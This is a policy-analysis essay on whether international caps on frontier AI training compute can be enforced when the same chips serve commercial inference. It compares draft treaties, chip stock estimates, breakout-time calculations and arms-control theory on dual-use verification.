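# Whether caps on frontier AI training compute can hold when the same chips serve commercial use

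## What a compute cap is, and why commercial chips make it hard to keep

A compute cap is a rule that forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation ("compute" for short). Several proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI rely on such caps because the most capable models have so far required very large training runs. Under a cap, companies could still train smaller models and sell access to their existing ones. Allowing this commercial use makes a cap hard to enforce, because companies train models and serve customers on the same kinds of chip, often in the same buildings. A government that wants the commercial work to continue therefore needs a way to check that nobody is using the chips for a training run above the cap.

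### Training, inference and the machines that do both

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with whatever a user types. Training sets the parameters. The developer runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicted the next fragment (a "token"), adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Post-training is further training after that first large run. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring procedure grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Inference means running a trained model, with its parameters fixed, to answer users or do tasks. Customers pay for inference.

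Developers count this work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token and inference about 2, because training also has to work backwards through the model to find how to adjust each parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Serving users would take the same amount by the time the model had processed 30 trillion tokens for them. Training and inference use the same multiplications, and reinforcement learning blurs the line further because producing those graded attempts is itself inference.

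An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of these operations at once. *10 AI chip terms to know*, a glossary from Amazon, which designs such chips and rents them out, describes the company's Trainium line as designed for both training and inference, despite its name. No single chip can train a frontier model, meaning one at or near the largest scale yet attempted, so developers use very fast connections to link thousands of chips into clusters. A data centre houses the clusters and supplies their power and cooling. It typically draws about twice as much electricity as the chips inside it, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI.

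AI computing power is usually compared against Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak. FLOP per second measures speed. The total compute used in a training run is measured in FLOP, and equals the number of chips times their working speed times the length of the run. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips explain 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs about 33% and faster chips about 27%. A developer with a smaller cluster can therefore reach a forbidden total by running it for longer, so a limit on cluster size alone would slow a large training run but not prevent it.

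By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest training run of known size produced xAI's Grok 4 and used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies disclose little about recent runs, so larger ones may well have happened since. A developer would need about 145,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed to finish a run of that size in 100 days.

### How many chips there are, and what they do

That is about 1% of the chips now running, or less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales up to the end of 2025 at around 20 million H100-equivalents. Perhaps 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. To convert chips to H100-equivalents, Epoch divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3.

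*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how an AI agreement might be enforced, cites Epoch for a world total of "20.2 million frontier AI chips". The figure is very likely in H100-equivalents, although the wording suggests physical chips. The total matches Epoch's, and the study's figure of 1.12 million for China is close to the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, an industry newsletter, gives for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Inspectors would have to find physical chips, and their number depends on the mix of old and new models.

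*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press report on Epoch's work, gives a 2.6-fold rise in the total peak 8-bit performance of all AI chips sold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Epoch's figures imply that about 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the earlier date, so the total would be near 31 million by mid-2026. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded numbers and the underlying data are uncertain, with most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* running to about 1.5 times either side of the central estimate. By Epoch's model, capacity to run AI agents for customers rose faster over the same year, by a factor of 4.6, because newer chips have more memory and move data faster. If the model is right, each unit of computing performance that an agreement might idle could do about 1.8 times as much of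 this commercial work as it could a year earlier.

Ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and Google alone held about a quarter. But owners and users are often different companies. The big owners rent chips to outside customers, supply their own AI laboratories, and run products such as search and advertising, and Epoch AI finds it unclear which of these uses is the largest. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers had at their disposal in December 2025, whoever owned it:

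| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of a running stock of 16 million. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommender systems, and work on images, biology and robotics. Chips also pass from one user to another by contract. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its competitor Anthropic the entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had used itself.

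Epoch AI's estimates do not include a worldwide split of compute between training and commercial service. The best recent evidence concerns OpenAI, which, on Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, research and development took the larger share. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* draws on the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It finds that they, like OpenAI, spend most of their R&D compute budget on experiments at various scales and other steps before the run that produces the finished model. That final run's share of the actual FLOP should be somewhat higher than its share of spending because, as Epoch AI notes, experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

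Nobody has shown that all five developers in the table split their compute as OpenAI did. If they did, research and training together would use about 3 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of the running stock. Final training runs would use a fraction of that, and a cap would forbid only the largest of them, so an inspector would have to find the small share of work that is unlawful.

The largest AI developers may come to hold more of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and that difference in growth continued, they would hold about 80% within five years. Inspectors would then have fewer companies to watch, but each company would still mix frontier training with other work.

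### What a cap does not cover

A compute cap prohibits training above a set amount of compute. A reporting threshold also sets an amount, but a developer may exceed it if it meets certain duties, such as notifying an authority or testing the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a reporting scheme of this kind. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check that it had done so before granting access. A developer that fails to report can correct the violation by filing the notice, because the training was allowed. Under a cap the training itself is the violation, so the developer has a stronger incentive to conceal it.

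Export controls govern who may buy chips, and where. An ordinary export control does not limit the size of the models a lawful buyer trains once it has the chips. A cap would bind the country that makes the chips as much as the one that imports them. Caps and export controls can work together, and Koopmanschap and Barten list export controls among the tools for keeping new chips from anyone who isn't monitored.

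A full pause would go further than a cap by stopping all work on more capable models, including the experiments and post-training that a cap allows. The most drastic version would switch the chips off. That version is the easiest to check, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the measure that stays reliable when all other monitoring leaves doubt. They also observe that reliable checks on what chips are doing would let permitted work continue and so win more political support. A cap has this advantage over a shutdown, but it requires somebody to establish what the chips are running.

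### Why regulators look to compute

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send abroad. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons to focus verification on compute: frontier AI requires it, large installations are easy to spot, governments can withhold chips from buyers, compute can be counted, and few companies control enough of it. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's data centres give a sense of the installations' size. They had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million average American homes.

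Because so few companies make advanced AI chips and their key components, chip production is much easier to monitor than chip use. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the Board. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that the Dutch firm ASML is the sole maker of the lithography machines for the most advanced circuits. With these companies' cooperation, the parties to an agreement could register every new chip when it is made. The registry could show that a rack of chips is in a particular building in Texas, but not whether it was used overnight to serve customers or to train a successor model.

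The Board also notes that developers can rent capacity in a country outside the arrangement, and that rivals would need to trust that the monitoring equipment contained no back door. Experts disagree on whether verification can be built into the chips themselves, with views ranging from impossible to achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars, not counting production at scale.

### Four questions that decide whether a cap can hold

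Permitted and forbidden work use the same chips and the same arithmetic, so a verifier has to tell them apart by other signs, such as how the chips communicate, how much power they draw over time, or what the operator's records contain. The checks must also protect the model's parameters and the customers' data, or companies and governments will refuse them. Post-training is especially hard to classify because it is a form of training that consists largely of inference.

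Monitoring declared data centres does not reveal undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish between tracking new chips and finding those already sold. They think tracking is feasible today because so few factories make the chips. If it worked perfectly, the search for existing chips would be needed only once, when the agreement began. But the existing stock is large, and they estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 145,000.

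A compute cap limits the FLOP used in training, but the danger it addresses depends on a model's capability. If better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, a cap that once excluded dangerous models will eventually allow them. Policymakers could lower the cap, but violations would then need smaller facilities, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first task to become intractable as the threshold falls. If policymakers leave the cap unchanged, more and more developers will want to exceed it. Epoch AI has projected tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

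*Would governments and companies accept a cap?* Koopmanschap and Barten leave commercial and sovereignty objections out of their analysis, which is reasonable in a technical study, but even a technically workable cap needs governments to agree to it and companies to comply. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, about 3% of American GDP. Investors have paid for much of that capacity because they expect better models as well as more customers. A cap would prevent some of that improvement in models and put inspectors in the data centres that serve customers.

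## How proposed caps are written and what they would allow

No government has adopted a compute cap. The existing drafts come from researchers and campaigners, and their limits on compute per training run differ by a factor of a thousand. Some would restrict only the training of new models, while others would slow the data centres that serve customers or limit the number of chips anyone can buy.

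### The drafts and their numbers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a moratorium on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulation of those above 10^21. Member states would have to ban developing, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP, so companies would have to withdraw models already on sale if their training had exceeded that limit.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, kept the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but would let companies keep running their existing models. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt development of AI far more capable than humans until developers know how to control it. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Developers could train freely up to 10^22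 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to open their code and data to inspection beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations could receive exemptions, even above 10^24.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from running these models but feasible to stop large modifications, so they propose a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. They would also ban research into more efficient training methods, because such methods would let developers train more capable models without exceeding the ceiling.

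*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a much higher ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, with reports to a regulator starting at 10^25. The ceiling covers all the compute that goes into a model's output, including both training and running the model. A second limit caps the speed at which a model runs at 10^20 FLOP per second. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2025) has the same ceiling on total compute and a stricter speed limit of 10^19 FLOP per second, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as the more centralised plan because it would route all frontier development through a single international body.

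*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanisms for a pause but does not set a compute ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as having a strict ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, but the paper gives that number only as an example of what regulatory proposals often cite and as a trigger for closer scrutiny. It proposes that a panel of experts regularly revise the threshold.

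| Draft | Ceiling on total compute (FLOP) | Oversight begins (FLOP) | Speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 | 10^21 | No limit |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | No fixed limit; monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19; licence from 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27, including use | 10^25 | 10^20; reports from 10^18 |
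| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |

These figures are less comparable than they look because a chip performs more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Read literally, this excludes most of the arithmetic in modern training, which uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues include these formats by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations in the developer's format, whichever is higher. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP per second with roughly 1,000 H100s, or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, but a B200 is ten times as fast only if one counts 4-bit operations on the B200 and 16-bit operations on the H100. A treaty that did not specify the number format could therefore allow one party several times as much computing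 as another.

### The ceilings beside existing models

Grok 4's training run, the largest known as of September 2025, used 500 times the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow and half of the 10^27 FLOP allowed in the two more permissive plans. The lower cap would also have ruled out models trained with far less compute, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B, which they put at about 5 × 10^24. They deliberately set the cap below the state of the art because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better methods will make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable than it is now.

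Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP as an amount larger than any system had used at the time of writing. If frontier training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run passed that amount early in 2026, though no public estimate confirms it. Governments negotiating a ceiling of 10^27 today might therefore be asking some developers to stop at a size already reached, although the ceiling was meant to leave room above the frontier.

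Existing laws set compute thresholds, but none of them bans training above those thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies from 10^26 operations. It requires developers to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and the largest companies must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, also uses 10^26 and imposes similar duties. A developer that met all these duties could lawfully carry out a training run the size of Grok 4's, which would exceed all three thresholds.

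In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) see such thresholds as a precedent for international agreements. The precedent is narrow. Legislators have accepted FLOP as a legal measure, and the European Commission can revise the EU threshold without a new vote of the full Parliament, a feature that Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend copying. But the laws provide no experience of making a company stop a training run it wants to finish. Aguirre similarly argues that the AI Act would not directly prevent anyone from developing a dangerous system.

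### Four things a cap can limit

A cap on the total FLOP of a training run restricts the models a company can sell in future but not its present service. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, OpenAI could double its number of users without getting closer to the cap, as long as it served them with existing models. Most customisation would still be allowed too. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a 100-billion-parameter model could be trained on about 17 billion more tokens before reaching 10^22 FLOP, where oversight begins. A firm adapting such a model to 100 million tokens of its own documents would use less than a hundredth of that compute.

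The ceiling would most restrict large-scale reinforcement learning, which companies now use to improve their products between large training runs. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning and self-play. Their definition therefore seems to cover the many attempts a model makes at each problem, although generating them is inference. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* instead requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's capability, however much compute they use. Companies would then need permission to make improvements that their customers pay for.

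Al Ramiah and colleagues also discuss enforcing a ceiling through the chips themselves. Under "offline licensing", each chip receives a budget of operations and stops or slows down when it has used them, until an authority renews the licence. The budget counts inference as well as training. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so a budget of 10^21 would last 29 days whether the chip was training a model or answering customers. The paper suggests that renewal could be automatic in normal times, but cloud companies would depend on it for all their business. A budget for each chip also does not limit the size of a training run by itself, because 100,000 chips with 10^21 operations each have 10^26 between them, so the authority would have to know which chips were working together.

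The two speed limits are the provisions most likely to affect existing commercial data centres, though how much depends on what they apply to. At 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100, the limit in *A Narrow Path* corresponds to 10,000 H100s and Aguirre's to 100,000. Applied to a single site, both would rule out facilities now in use. Colossus 1, with its 300,000 H100-equivalents, has three times the computing speed allowed by the higher limit and thirty times that allowed by the lower one, and would exceed both even if Anthropic, its tenant, never trained anything there. The owner could comply by dividing the chips among three buildings under the higher limit or thirty under the lower. Customers might notice little, but inspectors would have more places to watch, which is why Scher and colleagues would require governments to gather chips into fewer sites.

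Aguirre's limit applies to the "compute rate of AI model outputs", not to sites, and is meant to stop an AI system from thinking so fast that people cannot control it. If regulators counted only the chips working on one user's answer, hardly any commercial service would come near the limit of 10^20 FLOP per second. If they counted every copy of a model together, the largest services would exceed it. OpenAI uses roughly half its compute to serve users, and by the end of 2025 the peak speed of that half was almost nine times the limit, although it is divided among several models. Cooperating agents fall somewhere between these readings, because Aguirre describes a system as "connected neural networks and other software". A company selling thousands of agents that work on one customer's project could not tell from his wording whether it was running one system or thousands.

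Where a speed limit applies to a site, it also sets a minimum time for a training run of a given size there. A site limited to a peak of 10^19 FLOP per second, running at 40% of that peak, would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A separate ceiling on total compute would therefore matter little, except for developers who combined several sites.

**The stock of chips.** The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow the governing council to limit annual chip production to what is needed to replace old chips, plus a "modest expansion" for approved uses. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose national quotas, based partly on the American system for controlled medicines. Each year, the Drug Enforcement Administration decides how much of each medicine manufacturers may make, based on projected legitimate need.

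This kind of limit would restrict every business that uses AI chips, including those with no interest in training. Worldwide capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and a limit that allowed only modest expansion would have made most of that growth illegal. Prices for inference would presumably rise, and hospitals, film studios and advertisers would bid against one another for a nearly fixed supply. Quotas that rose with legitimate demand would avoid this, but demand for inference is growing so fast that they would soon permit the stock of chips they were meant to prevent.

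The same draft would restrict who may hold chips. Owners of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to move it into a declared facility or declare the facility it is already in. Moving chips afterwards would require 14 days' notice and approval. Large cloud companies could keep their buildings and keep renting out capacity under monitoring. A university or small firm with a few dozen chips on site might have to hand them to a data centre and use them remotely. Countries outside the agreement would find it hard to buy any chips.

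One kind of limit applies to the links between chips. Training across thousands of chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data continuously, while a chatbot's answer usually needs only a small group of chips. An authority could therefore cap the capacity of the cables, or fix which chips may communicate with which, without disturbing most inference. The proposals by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Aguirre all include some version of this. Of the four kinds of limit, it comes closest to physically separating forbidden work from permitted work. It would still hamper lawful commercial training, which uses the same fast links, and any service that spreads a very large model over more chips than the rule allows.

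The separation is already weakening. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which training reached comparable results with about a hundredth of the link capacity previously required. They conclude that limits on link capacity are worth having only alongside limits on total compute.

### How long a forbidden run would take

All of these drafts leave a very large number of chips in commercial use. How quickly a government or company could misuse them follows from a simple formula:

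time = cap ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

The table assumes 40% utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. If Koopmanschap and Barten's world total is in H100-equivalents, 1% of it is 202,000.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 4 years | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days | 289 days |
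| 202,000 (1% of the world total) | 3.4 hours | 72 days | 143 days |
| 300,000 (Colossus 1) | 2.3 hours | 48 days | 96 days |

The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP on the same assumptions. Their own estimate is two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Either is long enough to make an illegal run of that size unattractive. However, their ceiling on post-training is ten times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, and on their assumptions 16 H100s would pass it in about 73 days. Someone with half a million dollars' worth of hardware could therefore break the post-training limit without owning a cluster that inspectors had a right to see. The obvious remedies are to monitor smaller clusters, which would draw in more small owners, or to raise the post-training ceiling.

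Breakout time is the arms-control term for how long a party would need to produce what an agreement forbids, once it has decided to break the agreement. Negotiators choose only the cap in the formula. The number of chips and their speed depend on what companies buy to serve customers, so breakout time depends largely on the commercial stock and shrinks as that stock grows, even if nobody breaks a rule. One per cent of the chips sold by mid-2025, about 120,000 H100-equivalents, would have needed 241 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. By mid-2026, 1% was about 310,000 H100-equivalents, which would have needed 93 days.

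These times cover only the computing. A violator would also need time to prepare data and code, take the chips away from paying customers, and connect them well enough to work as one machine. Chips scattered over many buildings would do worse than 40%. But a violator could save time by starting from an existing model.

A lower cap makes more of the training run for a dangerous model illegal, though the run itself takes just as long. Suppose somebody with 202,000 H100-equivalents wants to train a model on the scale of Grok 4. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the run becomes a violation after 3.4 hours, and the other parties have most of the 72-day run left to discover and stop it. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the entire run is legal with the necessary licence. A developer who wanted to go further could train openly for 143 days and would violate the cap only by continuing past that point. Inspectors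 would already know about the run, which helps, but they would have very little time to react once it became illegal.

Scher and colleagues address the objection that leaving the chips in existence makes breakout too quick. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough to break out. Their plan still keeps the chips, because running today's models has value and because they are optimistic that strong verification, backed by governments willing to act, would stop a violator in time. They therefore disagree with supporters of full shutdown about how quickly governments could detect and stop a violation. Commercial use is safe under their plan only if other governments can do so within weeks.

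### What a treaty text can settle

A written draft can specify which work is lawful, who decides doubtful cases, and who loses out when doubt remains. Scher and colleagues are unusually explicit on the last point. Under their draft, if the agreement's technical body judges that it cannot tell whether chips are doing forbidden work, the owner must switch them off. This rule puts the cap ahead of commerce, so how much business a company could keep would depend on how good the inspectors' methods are. A medium-sized training run would need approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors, so either government could hold up a company in the other's country. An investor could estimate from the text what both provisions might cost.

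But a draft's wording is poor evidence that its rules would work. Scher and colleagues leave the definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring chip factories to unwritten annexes. They believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out today, but this depends on inspection methods that the draft lists and does not test. They also say that the political will is absent.

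A treaty also cannot stop a state from leaving. Miotti's treaty would let a state withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The state would keep its data centres, and with 1% of the world's chips it could then lawfully train a model with 10^27 FLOP in 143 days.

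## Theory: when states can limit technology that industry also uses

A government that joins a compute cap will want to check what other countries' data centres are doing, and those countries will hesitate to allow it. Political scientists have studied this problem in arms control, and their work predicts which technologies states can limit by agreement. Because nearly all their evidence concerns weapons, and AI chips are not weapons, some parts of the theory apply to compute better than others.

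### Why rivals may find no acceptable level of inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals rarely agree to limit arms when both could build fewer weapons, keep the same balance of power and save money. Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of world output. The usual explanation for the lack of agreements is that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

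On this account, states refuse because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also sees what else is there and how best to attack it. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that catches cheating often enough to deter it, but reveals too little for the inspecting state to gain by abandoning the agreement and exploiting what it has learned.

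Coe and Vaynman express this as a game between state A, which monitors, and state B, which may arm. In each period B can secretly spend an amount k on an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. B has no reason to cheat as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is the most A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than under the punishment for cheating. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward multiplied by B's chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

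As an illustration, suppose δ is close to 1, S = 20, G = 100 and k = 1. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success in each period, A needs a detection probability of at least 16%. If the chance of success is 10%, A needs at least 39%, or 44% if the attempt also costs nothing. Commercial chips lower the cost of an attempt and raise its chance of success, because a country with a large commercial stock has already paid for the hardware and can finish a forbidden training run sooner. Monitoring therefore has to improve as the industry grows.

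If A's own intelligence is good enough, the two states can sign an agreement without inspections. Otherwise B has to admit inspectors, and an agreement is possible only if B can safely allow the minimum inspection that A needs. Often B can't, and then no level of inspection works. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. In an online appendix, they extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results hold.

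The model assumes that everyone learns immediately when B has armed successfully, because B wants to bargain from its new strength. This fits AI poorly, since a government that completed a forbidden training run might prefer to keep the resulting AI system secret and use it for espionage or further research. If success stayed hidden, the λ on the left side of the condition would disappear, and the 39% in the example would become 50%.

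Coe and Vaynman test the argument in three settings. Between 1990 and 2003, the United States could not confirm from outside that Iraq had given up its banned weapons programmes. Even after suspending the programmes, Iraq obstructed inspections, because the office that concealed them also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the Americans were trying to overthrow. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but did not limit armies or aircraft. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that they could monitor by satellite. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did include inspections, but only after American negotiators dropped their demand to inspect any site at any time.

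The arms races in these settings are important cases because they account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman also chose the settings for their variety, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often the trade-off decides the outcome elsewhere.

### How the technology changes the bargain

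In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how civilian use of a technology affects the same trade-off. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so they focus on two properties that vary across technologies.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether they come from different development and production processes, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other.

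Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much sensitive information monitoring reveals. An inspector in a drone factory might learn about other drones that share the same parts, about the country's capacity to build more in wartime, and about trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe judge integration by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit.

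They collected 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as vehicles for weapons since the industrial revolution, and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Because some technologies changed character over time, the list gives 29 episodes. The counts below come from their table of outcomes.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Example | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
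|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Long-range rockets since 1970 | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Aeroplanes | 16 | 16, including 3 forced on defeated countries |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Nuclear technology | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to tell apart | High | Space technology since 1970 | 5 | 1 |

Limits on missiles became easier to agree on once missiles could be told apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it wanted to inspect both missile and space sites, and the Soviets refused inspections. By the end of the decade, missiles were going into underground silos, while space rockets were getting larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed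 on limits in the 1970s.

Civilian and military nuclear technology have remained hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But inspectors at such a plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and many states have let them in. Military aeroplanes are distinctive enough that states can rely on their own intelligence or on inspections confined to certain places.

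Vaynman and Volpe call the last group in the table the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification arrangements.

Space technology began in the group most favourable to limits. Early satellites had narrow, recognisable purposes, and the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections. During the 1970s, engineers built spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair or disable it, and armies and businesses came to depend on satellites for many more purposes. The superpowers then tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was not a weapon but could not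 find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that too many ordinary spacecraft could attack satellites for anyone to verify a complete ban, and that inspections would reveal too much. Space technology had become harder to limit in both respects as its civilian uses spread, which is a discouraging precedent for AI chips.

### Where AI compute falls

Vaynman and Volpe left chips out of their data because a chip cannot be a weapon by itself. In their online appendix, however, they briefly rate semiconductors and high-performance computers, judging both to be highly integrated, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. They warn against counting such cases as support for the theory. States had little to gain from limiting these technologies, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence of whether verification would have been possible.

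Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Any sign of a system's military purpose would be deep in its code, which governments would not show one another. Vaynman and Volpe instead suggest regulating what states do with AI, although such rules take effect only after some harm has occurred.

Other analysts reach similar conclusions from the breadth of AI's uses. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* observes that no international agreement has restricted industrial automation, despite its many military uses. The think tank CNAS (2022) considers a ban on all military AI infeasible but thinks states could prohibit particular uses.

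These arguments are mostly about military AI, but a compute cap applies to training for any purpose. An inspector would need to know only how much compute went into training a model, not whether its use is military or commercial. A cap therefore avoids the hardest task that Vaynman and Volpe describe, though the inspector must still tell training from inference and add up the compute of runs split among several sites.

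There is a reasonable case for grouping frontier compute with nuclear technology. A cluster big enough for a frontier training run is conspicuous, and its chips come from only a few makers. Other countries could find the site from outside but would need inspectors or instruments to learn what was happening inside, as they would with a nuclear plant.

The comparison fails on integration. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the American defence website War on the Rocks, that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who examined the workloads in a large cloud data centre could learn about a bank, a ministry and a rival's unreleased model on the same visit, whereas a nuclear inspector learns mainly about nuclear matters. An operator can also switch a well-connected cluster from serving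 customers to training by loading different software, which is much faster than converting a factory. Daley concludes that frontier compute sits "uneasily" between missiles in silos, which are easy to monitor, and biotechnology, which is not.

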